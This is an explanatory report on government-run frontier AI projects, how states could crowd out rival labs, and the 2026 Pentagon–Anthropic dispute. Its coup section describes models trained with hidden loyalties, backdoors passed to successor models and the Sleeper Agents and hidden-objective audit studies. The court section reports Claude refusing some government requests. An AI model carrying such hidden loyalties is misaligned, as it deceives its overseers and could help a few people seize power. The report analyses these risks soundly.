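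The United States could afford this, since even $7 billion is about a tenth of 1% of annual federal spending. The same sum would be several percent of Switzerland's federal budget, so a small country would probably have to join a multinational project or accept a model well behind the frontier. A rich country could mostly solve the problems of chips, electricity and trial runs with money, although it might have to wait for the chips. Money could also partly solve the problem of pay if the government used a contractor that can set its own salaries.

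More money would do less to fix unstable budgets and slow decisions. Congress could stabilise the budget by approving several years of funding at once, and a director with the authority to place orders without committee approval could speed up decisions. Both changes would require politicians to give up some control over a very expensive programme, and democratic control is one of the main reasons people want a public model.

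Even a company with plenty of money and freedom can fail. Meta has nearly as much compute as Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and its chief executive can spend billions without approval from Congress. Meta's Llama 4 models still disappointed many developers in April 2025, and the company then tried to fix the problem by hiring. A government would start with less experience than Meta had.

The United States could probably produce a model that stayed close to the frontier for a while, especially if it hired an experienced company to train it. Staying there longer would be harder, because the government laboratory would have to keep up with several companies and would fall behind if it made one or two bad technical choices. The government could pay for two competing laboratories, at nearly twice the cost. But it would have to be willing to close the weaker one, and the members of Congress from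 that laboratory's area would almost certainly oppose the closure.

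## How could a state programme shut out its rivals?

When a government laboratory falls behind private companies, officials can spend more on it or slow the companies down. They can do the latter in at least seven ways, most of which don't involve banning anyone. Some would need a new law, but others need only the ordinary powers a government has as a customer, landlord or record keeper, and those tend to be the hardest for outsiders to notice.

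### Priority claims on chips and electricity

The US government can get chips ahead of other buyers under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the law behind DX ratings. A rated order takes priority even over orders that other customers placed earlier, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026). An allocation is a stronger measure, in which officials decide how to divide a material across a whole market. The department treats any request for one as "extraordinary" and requires its senior leaders to take part.

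*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that a government could use these powers to take so much compute that nobody outside its project could train a frontier model. Ownership of the companies would not change, and they would keep their legal right to compete. The paper adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

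The legal tests give the president wide discretion. To control the civilian distribution of a material, the president has to find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without causing real hardship in the civilian market. A bill now before Congress would narrow the power. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that priority ratings would also require a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by August nobody had introduced a version in the Senate. The emergency requirement may not restrain presidents much, since they can declare national emergencies themselves.

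Most of the act's powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026. The temporary budget law that expires on 11 December seems to have kept them in force, because the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft (2026) contains an extension.

A rated order leaves a record, since the supplier has to know about the rating. *Defense Production Act*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes six separate systems for ratings and allocations, each with its own regulations and penalties. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency must total its rated orders every year, with a separate total for those at the highest priority. But annual totals don't show whose orders were delayed. A rival lab would probably learn of a delay sooner, when its chips arrived late and the supplier blamed the government.

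The government can claim electricity too, because the Energy Department's definition of energy includes it. *Trump’s DPA Play*, from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the government can also require manufacturers to put federal or domestic orders for energy equipment ahead of exports. That could hurt data centres in allied states as much as those in China.

The government doesn't need the act to shut out a company where it owns the power supply. Smith (2026), in *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease*, reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was helping decide which AI company would get government-controlled electricity at a federally owned site in Ohio, where OpenAI hoped to lease the data centre. A company that lost out would have no rated order to complain about, because the government would just have chosen a different tenant.

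The act also lets the government subsidise producers, and critics already see favouritism in this. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) accuses administrations of both parties of using the act to support favoured industries, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) covers a recent case, though neither involves chips.

### How much a claim on chips could slow a rival

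To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose a country has 100 units of chips. Four AI labs buy 20 each, and everyone else buys the other 20. A frontier training run needs 15 unit-years, equivalent to 15 units running for a year or 30 for six months. A lab that puts all 20 of its units on the run finishes in nine months.

The government then claims 40 units for its own laboratory. Suppliers divide the remaining 60 in proportion to what their customers used to buy, so each lab gets 12. A run now takes a lab 15 months (15/12 of a year) and the state four and a half months (15/40 of a year). The state can finish three runs before a rival finishes one, even though it has not banned any rival.

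Officials could also exempt one lab from the cuts, perhaps because its owner supports the president. That lab keeps its 20 units, and the remaining customers, who used to buy 80, have to share 40. The other three labs get 10 each, so their runs take twice as long as the favoured lab's.

| | Before the claim | Equal cuts | One lab exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | No chips | 40 units, 4.5 months | 40 units, 4.5 months |
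| Favoured lab | 20 units, 9 months | 12 units, 15 months | 20 units, 9 months |
| Each other lab | 20 units, 9 months | 12 units, 15 months | 10 units, 18 months |

These figures make the labs' position look better than it is, because labs also need chips to answer their users. Suppose each lab had been using 10 of its 20 units for that, so that a training run took 18 months even before the claim. With equal cuts, a lab that kept serving all its users would have two units left for training, and the run would take seven and a half years. In practice, the lab would turn some users away and lose the income meant to pay for the next run.

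The example assumes, however, that the supply of chips is fixed. If manufacturers could make 40 extra units for the state, the labs would lose nothing. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* raises the possibility of a glut, which would make the state's claim nearly harmless and make it hard for a president to find that chips were scarce. A lab might also discover a way to train with less compute, but it would have to cut the compute for a run by 40% just to get back to nine months.

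### Licences for large training runs

A licence would restrict rivals more openly. American officials have no obvious power to license training runs in general, so Congress would probably have to pass a law. The nearest federal precedent is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to report plans to the government for training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A licence with the same threshold would have covered Grok 4, by Epoch AI's estimate of its compute, but not Apertus.

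A company that had reported its plans under Biden's order could go ahead. If it needed a licence, it would have to wait for one, and the wait can be enough to exclude it. If the state laboratory were exempt and its competitors had to wait six months for their licences, a competitor with 20 units would take 15 months to produce a model instead of nine. The claim on chips caused the same delay, but here the competitor keeps all its chips.

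If the licensing agency published the date of each application and decision, outsiders could check whether the companies that had annoyed the president waited longest. But with only a handful of frontier developers, they would have few cases to compare, and an official could nearly always find something unusual about a delayed application. That might be a legitimate reason for the delay, since licensing has a real safety purpose. Forethought's proposal that labs get central approval for much more capable models, for example, is meant to make it safer to have several labs.

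### Secrecy rules

Officials already have much of the power they would need to shut out rivals through secrecy. They can classify what government staff and contractors produce, and since 1951 they have been able to order inventors to keep patent applications secret. Atomic secrecy law covers even more private work.

Suppose the state laboratory discovers a training method that halves the compute a run needs. If officials classify it, everyone else still needs twice as much. A researcher who leaves the laboratory can't use the method in her next job, so companies have less reason to hire her. A rival that discovers the same method independently might have to stop publishing about it, or even using it.

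Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether officials were keeping secrets to protect the country or their own laboratory. Some secrets would deserve protection, as the weaknesses in cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026 probably do. An outsider might notice that a group of researchers had stopped publishing, but couldn't judge whether the reason was good. Members of Congress with access to classified information could inspect the programme, but they would need technical advisers to understand what they saw, and they couldn't tell voters about it.

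### Data, purchasing and prices

Large technology companies use similar methods against smaller ones. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identifies four ways they can put pressure on a competitor: through compute, data, access to models and distribution to customers. A government could use all four.

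Governments hold tax files, medical records and results from national laboratories that no company could collect for itself. An agency could give all of this data to the state's model and use paperwork to delay everyone else's access by two years. The advantage may grow with time because, as Corrigan explains, a better model attracts more users, who generate data for improving it further.

If an agency refused a company's request for data, the company might not know who else had asked, or on what terms they got it. Corrigan gives a private-sector example where the terms were visible. Microsoft raised the price of access to its Bing search engine shortly after announcing that it would add OpenAI's models to Bing, and shortly before DuckDuckGo, which relied on Bing, released an AI search product. Even then, an outsider can't be sure of the motive. The motive for refusing access to medical records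 would be even harder to judge, because privacy is often a good reason to say no.

Purchasing is easier to watch. An agency could write a tender that only one model can win, for example by requiring the supplier to train it at a federal site. It could also require hospitals and universities to use the state's model as a condition of their grants. Once staff have built their work around one system, moving to another is expensive, as Corrigan describes for cloud computing. But tenders and grant conditions are usually public, and a company that loses a federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office. An official who phoned a university to recommend the government's model would leave no such record.

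The state could also sell its model for less than it costs to run, which would require a subsidy from Congress but no power over competitors. Suppose providing a hospital with the public model costs $90,000 a year and taxpayers cover $30,000, so the hospital pays $60,000. A start-up that could do the same work for $70,000 would lose the customer even though its costs are lower. A private company that sold at a loss would eventually have to raise its prices or find more investors, but a government can keep selling at a loss for as long as Congress funds it.

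The start-up might not be able to sue, either. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that Flamingo Industries, a company that made mail sacks, couldn't sue the US Postal Service under antitrust law, because the service is part of the federal government and the law doesn't apply to it.

Outsiders can see the price of a public model, but they need honest accounts to work out what it costs to provide. If another agency paid for the chips, the laboratory's accounts might leave out its largest expense. A low price doesn't prove bad intentions, since many people want a public option mainly for cheap access.

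### Early access for chosen users

Whoever controls a model's release can let some people use it before others. The state can do this with its own model without a special law, and it may be able to use informal pressure to influence who gets access to a private company's model.

There are good reasons for early access. Software companies, for example, may need time to fix the weaknesses a new model can find before criminals start using the model. But two months' early access to a much better model would also be worth a fortune to an investment firm, and a political party might value it even more.

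Officials may want to limit access to a model because computing capacity is short, even when they have nothing against the people they leave out. Ehsan (2026), in *The White House Is Now Hoarding AI Tokens*, repeats a podcast's claim that the White House opposed wider access to Anthropic's Mythos model partly because it knew capacity was short. That is thin evidence, but the motive is plausible, since during a shortage each new user competes with existing users for the same chips.

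This may be the hardest of the seven methods to detect, because the people left out might not know that the model exists. They might notice that a rival firm had suddenly become very good at something, but without a list of who had access and when, they could only guess why.

### Forethought's worry about a single project

These methods become politically dangerous when they weaken people who could otherwise hold the government to account. Forethought argues that an exclusive state project would do this even if nobody in it intended to, partly through its effect on outside experts. An engineer at one frontier lab can recognise a misleading claim about another lab's model, and her employer may benefit if she exposes it. If all frontier work moved into one project, people like her would either join it or gradually lose touch with the newest systems.

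Everyone outside the project would probably have worse AI too. Companies with competitors have to keep selling better models to more people, but a single project could keep its best model for itself without losing customers. This matters more for the far more powerful systems Forethought has in mind than it would for a slightly better chatbot. A newspaper investigating a government that had such a system would be at a serious disadvantage without anything comparable.

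The project would also have closer ties to the government than any one of several labs could. A president has limited time and can't closely control five labs, but could control one much more easily. The lab would gain access to the state's other resources, and the lab and the government would each become less able to act as a check on the other.

Good rules could reduce these dangers. For example, the government could let companies adapt and sell the project's models, or forbid the project from funding political lobbying. Forethought doubts that such rules would last. A company in a competitive market has to sell access to survive, whereas a single project would share its models only as long as official policy required it. Once the project was powerful enough, it might ignore that policy.

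The danger that a state project adds depends on what would happen without one. A single private lab might pull far ahead if its AI became good enough to speed up the lab's own research. Power would then be concentrated in a company, so a state project would add less danger than it seems to. Forethought takes this possibility seriously but thinks governments could prevent it, for instance by making the leading lab sell access cheaply.

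Whether a single project is worth the risk of dictatorship also depends on how dangerous AI itself is. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept a higher risk of dictatorship in return for a slower and more careful project, but that would be reasonable only if a single project was in fact more careful.

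### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), another Forethought paper, examines the worst case. People who seize power have always needed a lot of help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can leak documents or work slowly. If AI systems could do their jobs, a small group might not need anyone else's cooperation. The paper describes three ways this could happen, which a plot could combine.

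In one scenario, AI systems are openly loyal to people in office. A head of state might order that the systems used by the army and the civil service follow the leader's instructions even when these break the law. The order could sound sensible, since generals want weapons they can control. Outsiders could detect this kind of loyalty by telling a system to do something plainly illegal and seeing whether it refused, but only if the government let them test it. A private supplier can at least decline to build such a system, though the American government's actions against Anthropic in 2026 suggest that declining can be expensive.

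In the second, someone inside a laboratory trains a model to behave normally until it has a chance to help a particular person take power. If that model helps to build its successors, it might pass this hidden loyalty on to them. The plotters may not need the loyalty of every system in the army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units did not intervene.

Experiments suggest that hidden behaviour is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A coup would require much more, because the model would have to identify the right moment on its own, and its hidden behaviour would have to go unnoticed by the engineers who worked on it every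 day.

In another Anthropic experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a secret objective and tested whether they could find it. The first three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all of them succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and it failed. This supports Forethought's concern about losing outside experts, but it also suggests that rival labs aren't much of a safeguard if their engineers can only talk to each other's models. Investigators need the kind of access the first three teams had, and an exclusive project could in principle grant it.

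The third route is exclusive access, the extreme form of early access for chosen users. A few leaders would have AI that could plan strategy, break into computers, design weapons and persuade people, while nobody else had anything comparable for defence. A short lead might be enough if AI was doing most AI research by then, because each improvement would help produce the next. A government that had taken 40% of the country's chips could also run more copies of its model than anyone else could run of theirs.

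All three routes depend on AI that is much more capable or much more widely used in government than it was in 2026, and no one knows how likely any of them is. Private executives could use the second and third too. But a head of state with an exclusive project would already command the army and would also control the only lab whose staff could properly examine the army's AI. If there were several labs, a suspicious general or member of Congress could ask another one to examine it.

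### The case that companies are worse

People who distrust technology companies can reply that leading private companies already shut out rivals, with much less public scrutiny. Three companies (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) control two-thirds of the world's cloud computing market, according to Corrigan, and all three develop AI. When OpenAI needed money and computing in January 2023, Microsoft invested $10 billion and became its exclusive cloud provider, with an exclusive licence to use OpenAI's models in its own products. Corrigan also warns that a company that sells access to its model can cut off a customer whose product competes with its own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has always closely watched how the company's chips are shared out among its cloud customers, The Information reports.

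Private companies don't guarantee an open market, but their power is easier to escape than a government's. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2025, and OpenAI now rents computing power from several of Microsoft's competitors. A company that mistreats its rivals also risks a government antitrust case, but if a state programme did the same, the government would have to bring the case against itself.

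Voters can remove a government, while most people can't remove Huang or Sam Altman. This is an advantage of public control, but elections are slow compared with AI. In the example with equal cuts, the state laboratory completes ten training runs in a four-year presidential term, and each rival completes three. An election also can't remedy a coup that has already succeeded. Voters have to know what happened, which they might not if the government relied on secrecy or early access, and many may not mind if the company harmed is unpopular.

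A public model can even make it easier for rivals to compete if the government publishes its weights. Suppose a lab with 12 units needs only three unit-years to adapt the state's published model, instead of 15 to train its own. It would have a competitive product in three months. The state's claim on chips would then have helped the lab, at least until the government stopped publishing. Corrigan agrees that open models make developers less vulnerable to pressure from a supplier, but doubts that they are enough without other measures to protect competition.

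Supporters of an exclusive project could hardly defend it this way, because they want it mainly to keep the weights from China, and anyone in China could download a published model.

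## Have governments used such power to favour some firms over others?

Governments have only begun to use their power over AI, but they have owned banks for a long time. A state-owned bank decides who gets cheap credit, much as a state laboratory would decide who gets the best model. Banks also record every loan, so economists can measure whether firms with ties to politicians get better terms.

### Loans to politicians' firms in Pakistan

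Khwaja and Mian (2005), in *Do Lenders Favor Politically Connected Firms?*, examined all corporate lending in Pakistan from 1996 to 2002, which covered more than 90,000 firms. They counted a firm as politically connected if one of its directors had the same full name as a candidate in the 1993 or 1997 elections. Almost a quarter of the firms were connected by this measure, and they borrowed 45% more than comparable firms and had a 50% higher default rate.

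All of the favouritism came from government banks, which did 64% of the lending. The default rate on their loans to connected firms was 11 percentage points higher than on their loans to other firms. At private banks, the two rates were almost the same.

Connected firms might simply want more credit, so Khwaja and Mian also looked at firms that borrowed from both kinds of bank. Suppose a textile maker with no politician on its board borrows 10 million rupees from private banks and 20 million from government banks. Khwaja and Mian estimate that a connected competitor with the same private borrowing would get about 26 million from government banks, or 29% more.

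The government appointed the heads and boards of its banks, and the boards controlled promotions and transfers. A politician could therefore get a helpful loan officer promoted or an unhelpful one transferred. When a politician connected to a firm won office, government banks lent the firm even more. They showed less favouritism when the politician's constituency had high turnout, which suggests voters can restrain the practice a little.

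Khwaja and Mian found political bias only at the government banks that were supposed to make a profit. Those with an explicit social purpose, such as lending to small businesses, had many defaults but showed no political bias. This is evidence against the more charitable explanation that government banks were funding risky but socially useful projects.

Khwaja and Mian estimate the cost to Pakistan at 0.3% to 1.9% of GDP a year. The higher figure includes losses from connected firms investing the money badly.

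### Cheaper credit in Italy

Sapienza (2004), in *The effects of government ownership on bank lending*, found milder favouritism in Italy, a richer country. She compared credit lines from state-owned and private banks between 1991 and 1995. Many companies borrowed from both kinds of bank in the same year, so wherever possible she compared credit lines to the same company. Otherwise she compared companies of similar size in the same industry and region, with the same score for risk of failure.

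State-owned banks charged about 0.44 percentage points less interest than private banks, after adjusting for differences between the banks. A company that borrowed €1 million would save about €4,400 a year. The discount alone doesn't prove political favouritism, since a government might want its banks to help companies that can't get credit elsewhere. But most of the companies already had credit from private banks and on average used less than 14% of it. State banks also gave better deals to large companies, which usually need the least help.

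Sapienza's most direct evidence is that state-owned banks charged lower interest rates in areas where their chairperson's party was stronger. Until 1993, a committee chose the heads of these banks, and parties held seats on it according to their strength in Parliament. In three meetings in late 1992, the committee filled 131 senior posts. Sapienza used newspapers to identify the chairperson's party at 36 banks.

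She considers other explanations. Companies in the poor south got larger discounts, which could be patronage or an honest attempt to develop the region. Some managers may have taken bribes or priced loans badly. But the link with election results is harder to explain in these ways.

### What banks can tell us about AI

A state laboratory would have the same weakness as these banks if politicians controlled its managers' careers. An official who decided which hospitals got fast access to a public model would be in much the same position as a Pakistani loan officer. But the comparison has limits. A country with stronger courts and newspapers might do better than Pakistan, where four elected governments were dismissed over alleged corruption and mismanagement in little more than a decade. The studies also measure help for friends rather than harm to competitors. And a firm that a government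 bank turned down could still try a private one, while a firm turned down by an exclusive state project would have no alternative.

Favouritism would be harder to detect in AI because there are far fewer companies to compare. Khwaja and Mian had data on about 113,000 pairs of firms and banks, while the United States has about five leading AI companies.

Private ownership doesn't prevent favouritism either. In *The Political Economy of Bank Lending*, Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2016) studied lending in Mexico between 2003 and 2012, when all its commercial banks were private. They looked at how loans changed when the chair of a Senate committee passed to a senator from a different state. A firm counted as politically connected only if its home state had elected a senator who chaired an important committee, according to the World Bank's summary of the research, *The political economy of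 bank lending*. Connected firms got larger and cheaper loans with more time to repay.

Mexico is in some ways the closest comparison with American AI. The US government doesn't own any frontier labs, but it buys from all of them and can restrict any of them. In 2026 it used both powers against Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's contract terms for the military allowed many uses, including some offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on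 Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out this history.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it disagreed.

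The Pentagon also had a serious argument, which was that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly accept that. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services, not only Anthropic's, permit "any lawful use".

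Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

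Anthropic refused. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then said that the Pentagon would move to a "better and more patriotic service" and that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

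The Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies began removing Claude within days. The formal designations followed on 3 March and relied on two laws. One, which Congress passed after becoming worried about attacks through imported technology, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts.

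### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's statement. According to an extract OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use the company's models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But the extract's limits on autonomous weapons depended on existing law and Pentagon policy, so OpenAI had accepted the basic term that Anthropic refused.

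In a message to staff that later leaked, Amodei said the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political fund that supports Trump. Amodei had an obvious interest in this explanation. A simpler one is that the Pentagon wanted a particular contract term and OpenAI agreed to it. In 2025 the Pentagon had offered agreements of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which suggests it had not already chosen a favourite.

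There is much better evidence that the government wanted to punish Anthropic than that it wanted to reward OpenAI. The difference may not matter much to a competitor, because excluding one supplier from a market with only a handful helps the others. Even so, many employees of OpenAI and Google, who stood to gain, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a record of the appeal.

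### The August ruling

On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the president's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the older law were illegal. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and had acted without giving the company a fair chance to respond.

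The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the company can't reach Claude once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and in court the government stopped relying on the claim that it could. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had been "increasingly hostile" in the press.

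Lin doubted that officials believed their own warning. On 4 March, the morning after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to use it. Officials would be unlikely to work with a company they expected to sabotage them.

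Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and said it could choose any supplier. She objected to the much wider penalties. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to end a contract, but a much weaker reason to stop a boot maker from using Claude.

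### The September ruling

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The majority pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Katsas found the possibility that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation "deeply sobering" (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

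Lin had been less impressed by such incidents. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. She found that in the version for national security users, the two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

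The courts were also applying different laws. The older one covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law covers any person who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that this still meant hostile states and other bad actors, but the majority read "manipulate" as simply to operate or control something skilfully. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that, on this reading, the court had to consider "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to MLex (2026), the Pentagon had told the appeals court that the two designations had different legal grounds, scopes and procedures.

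The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, so the different definitions don't explain everything. Lin thought the Pentagon was punishing a critic. The majority in Washington thought it had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. There is evidence for both views. The dispute began with the contract term, but a refusal to sign doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to ban the company's unrelated business with other firms.

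Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law was meant for "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a company becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce contract restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that the ruling gives officials a way to coerce suppliers. The ruling does give officials more leverage in negotiations, because a company that insists on its own terms now risks being labelled a security risk as well as losing the contract.

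The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the court in May that the Pentagon feared a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic, meaning further uses the company would refuse to allow. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer replied that an agency that doesn't trust a model can decline to buy it. Swingle answered that the Pentagon had to act quickly. That urgency may justify removing Claude from military systems, but Hegseth's announcement gave the Pentagon up to six months to do it.

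On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to reconsider. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Congress may also act. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions a defence bill that would stop the government from calling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

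### How much harm the Pentagon could do

After the two rulings, the military and its contractors still could not use Claude for Pentagon work, but other agencies could, and so could the contractors in their other business. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it still released new frontier models in November. The government had hurt Anthropic but had not driven it out of the field, largely because the company had so many private customers.

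A smaller lab might not have survived the designation. When the appeals court refused to suspend it in April, the judges referred to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A start-up that depended on one large defence contractor could go bankrupt before a court decided whether the government had acted legally. In this case, the first final ruling took almost six months.

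Supporters of a state laboratory could argue that if the Pentagon had had its own frontier model, it would not have needed to threaten a supplier over contract terms. But it would also have had less reason to compromise. Michael was still negotiating on 4 March because the Pentagon wanted Claude, which Hegseth himself had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". A government with an equally good model could exclude a company that criticised it without losing any capability.

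### The export directive of June 2026

The government's other action against Anthropic affected private customers directly. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Fable or Mythos models. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company said it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

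The government's security concern was substantial. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Without those safeguards, the models could help a user find unknown weaknesses in software and write programs to exploit them. Foreign intelligence services could have used the models for this through an ordinary account. Mayer Brown thinks publicly reported facts supported the Commerce Department's fear that such services would benefit. The government also had a reason not to explain its concern publicly in detail, because doing so might have helped other people find the method.

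Critics objected to the order's breadth and legal basis. The order treated a Canadian accountant the same as a Chinese spy. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it didn't already have that power. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government.

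The charge of favouritism arises because only Anthropic got a letter. Anthropic said the weakness was minor and that other companies' models had similar ones. If so, the government's choice is hard to explain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports speculation that the government was singling the company out because of the Pentagon dispute. It adds that the department could have ended the speculation by publishing its concerns and saying whether other models were likely to face the same restrictions.

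On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Anthropic said these partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5. The government withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after it imposed them.

### Approved partners and GPT-5.6

OpenAI also limited a launch on 26 June, this time at the government's request. After showing officials what GPT-5.6 could do, it initially released the model only to a few "trusted partners", whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release within weeks.

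This is fairly strong evidence that officials were not simply trying to help OpenAI at Anthropic's expense. If they had been, they would have let OpenAI sell its new model to everyone while Fable 5 was unavailable. But they did not treat the companies equally. OpenAI got a request before its launch and could plan for it, while Anthropic got an order that forced it to cut off existing customers. Anthropic had not been protected by its earlier cooperation, which included briefing officials from several agencies on Mythos in April before letting anyone outside the company use it.

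Even a short delay can be expensive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, points out that a lab recovers much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026). If that period lasts four months, 18 days without sales is about 15% of it. Ball also doubts that anyone would build a $100 billion data centre to serve only "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access". He joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case, so he is not neutral, but his reasoning applies to every lab.

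Approved lists also affect competition among customers. Suppose two companies sell software that protects hospitals from hackers, and only one is a trusted partner. For a few weeks, that company can search its products for weaknesses with a model its competitor can't use. It is reasonable to begin with organisations that run power grids and water systems. But without published criteria, the excluded company can't tell whether it failed a security test or was left out because it didn't know the right official.

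The June restrictions look more like improvisation than a plan to favour anyone. The government had no established procedure for a model with dangerous new abilities, so it used an export law that fitted badly and then made exceptions. Improvising is also risky, because officials who decide each case privately can favour a friend without breaking any rule. A government with its own laboratory would also have had something to gain from the delay, since customers who lost Fable 5 in June could have switched to the state's model, and some might have stayed with it.

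### South Korea's contest

South Korea chose its favoured developers more openly. In 2025 its science ministry held a contest to create national AI models, offering about 530 billion won (roughly $390 million) of support in chips, data and help with hiring. The ministry wanted models at least 95% as good as the world's best. Fifteen teams applied, and in August the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to test them about every six months and drop the weakest until two remained.

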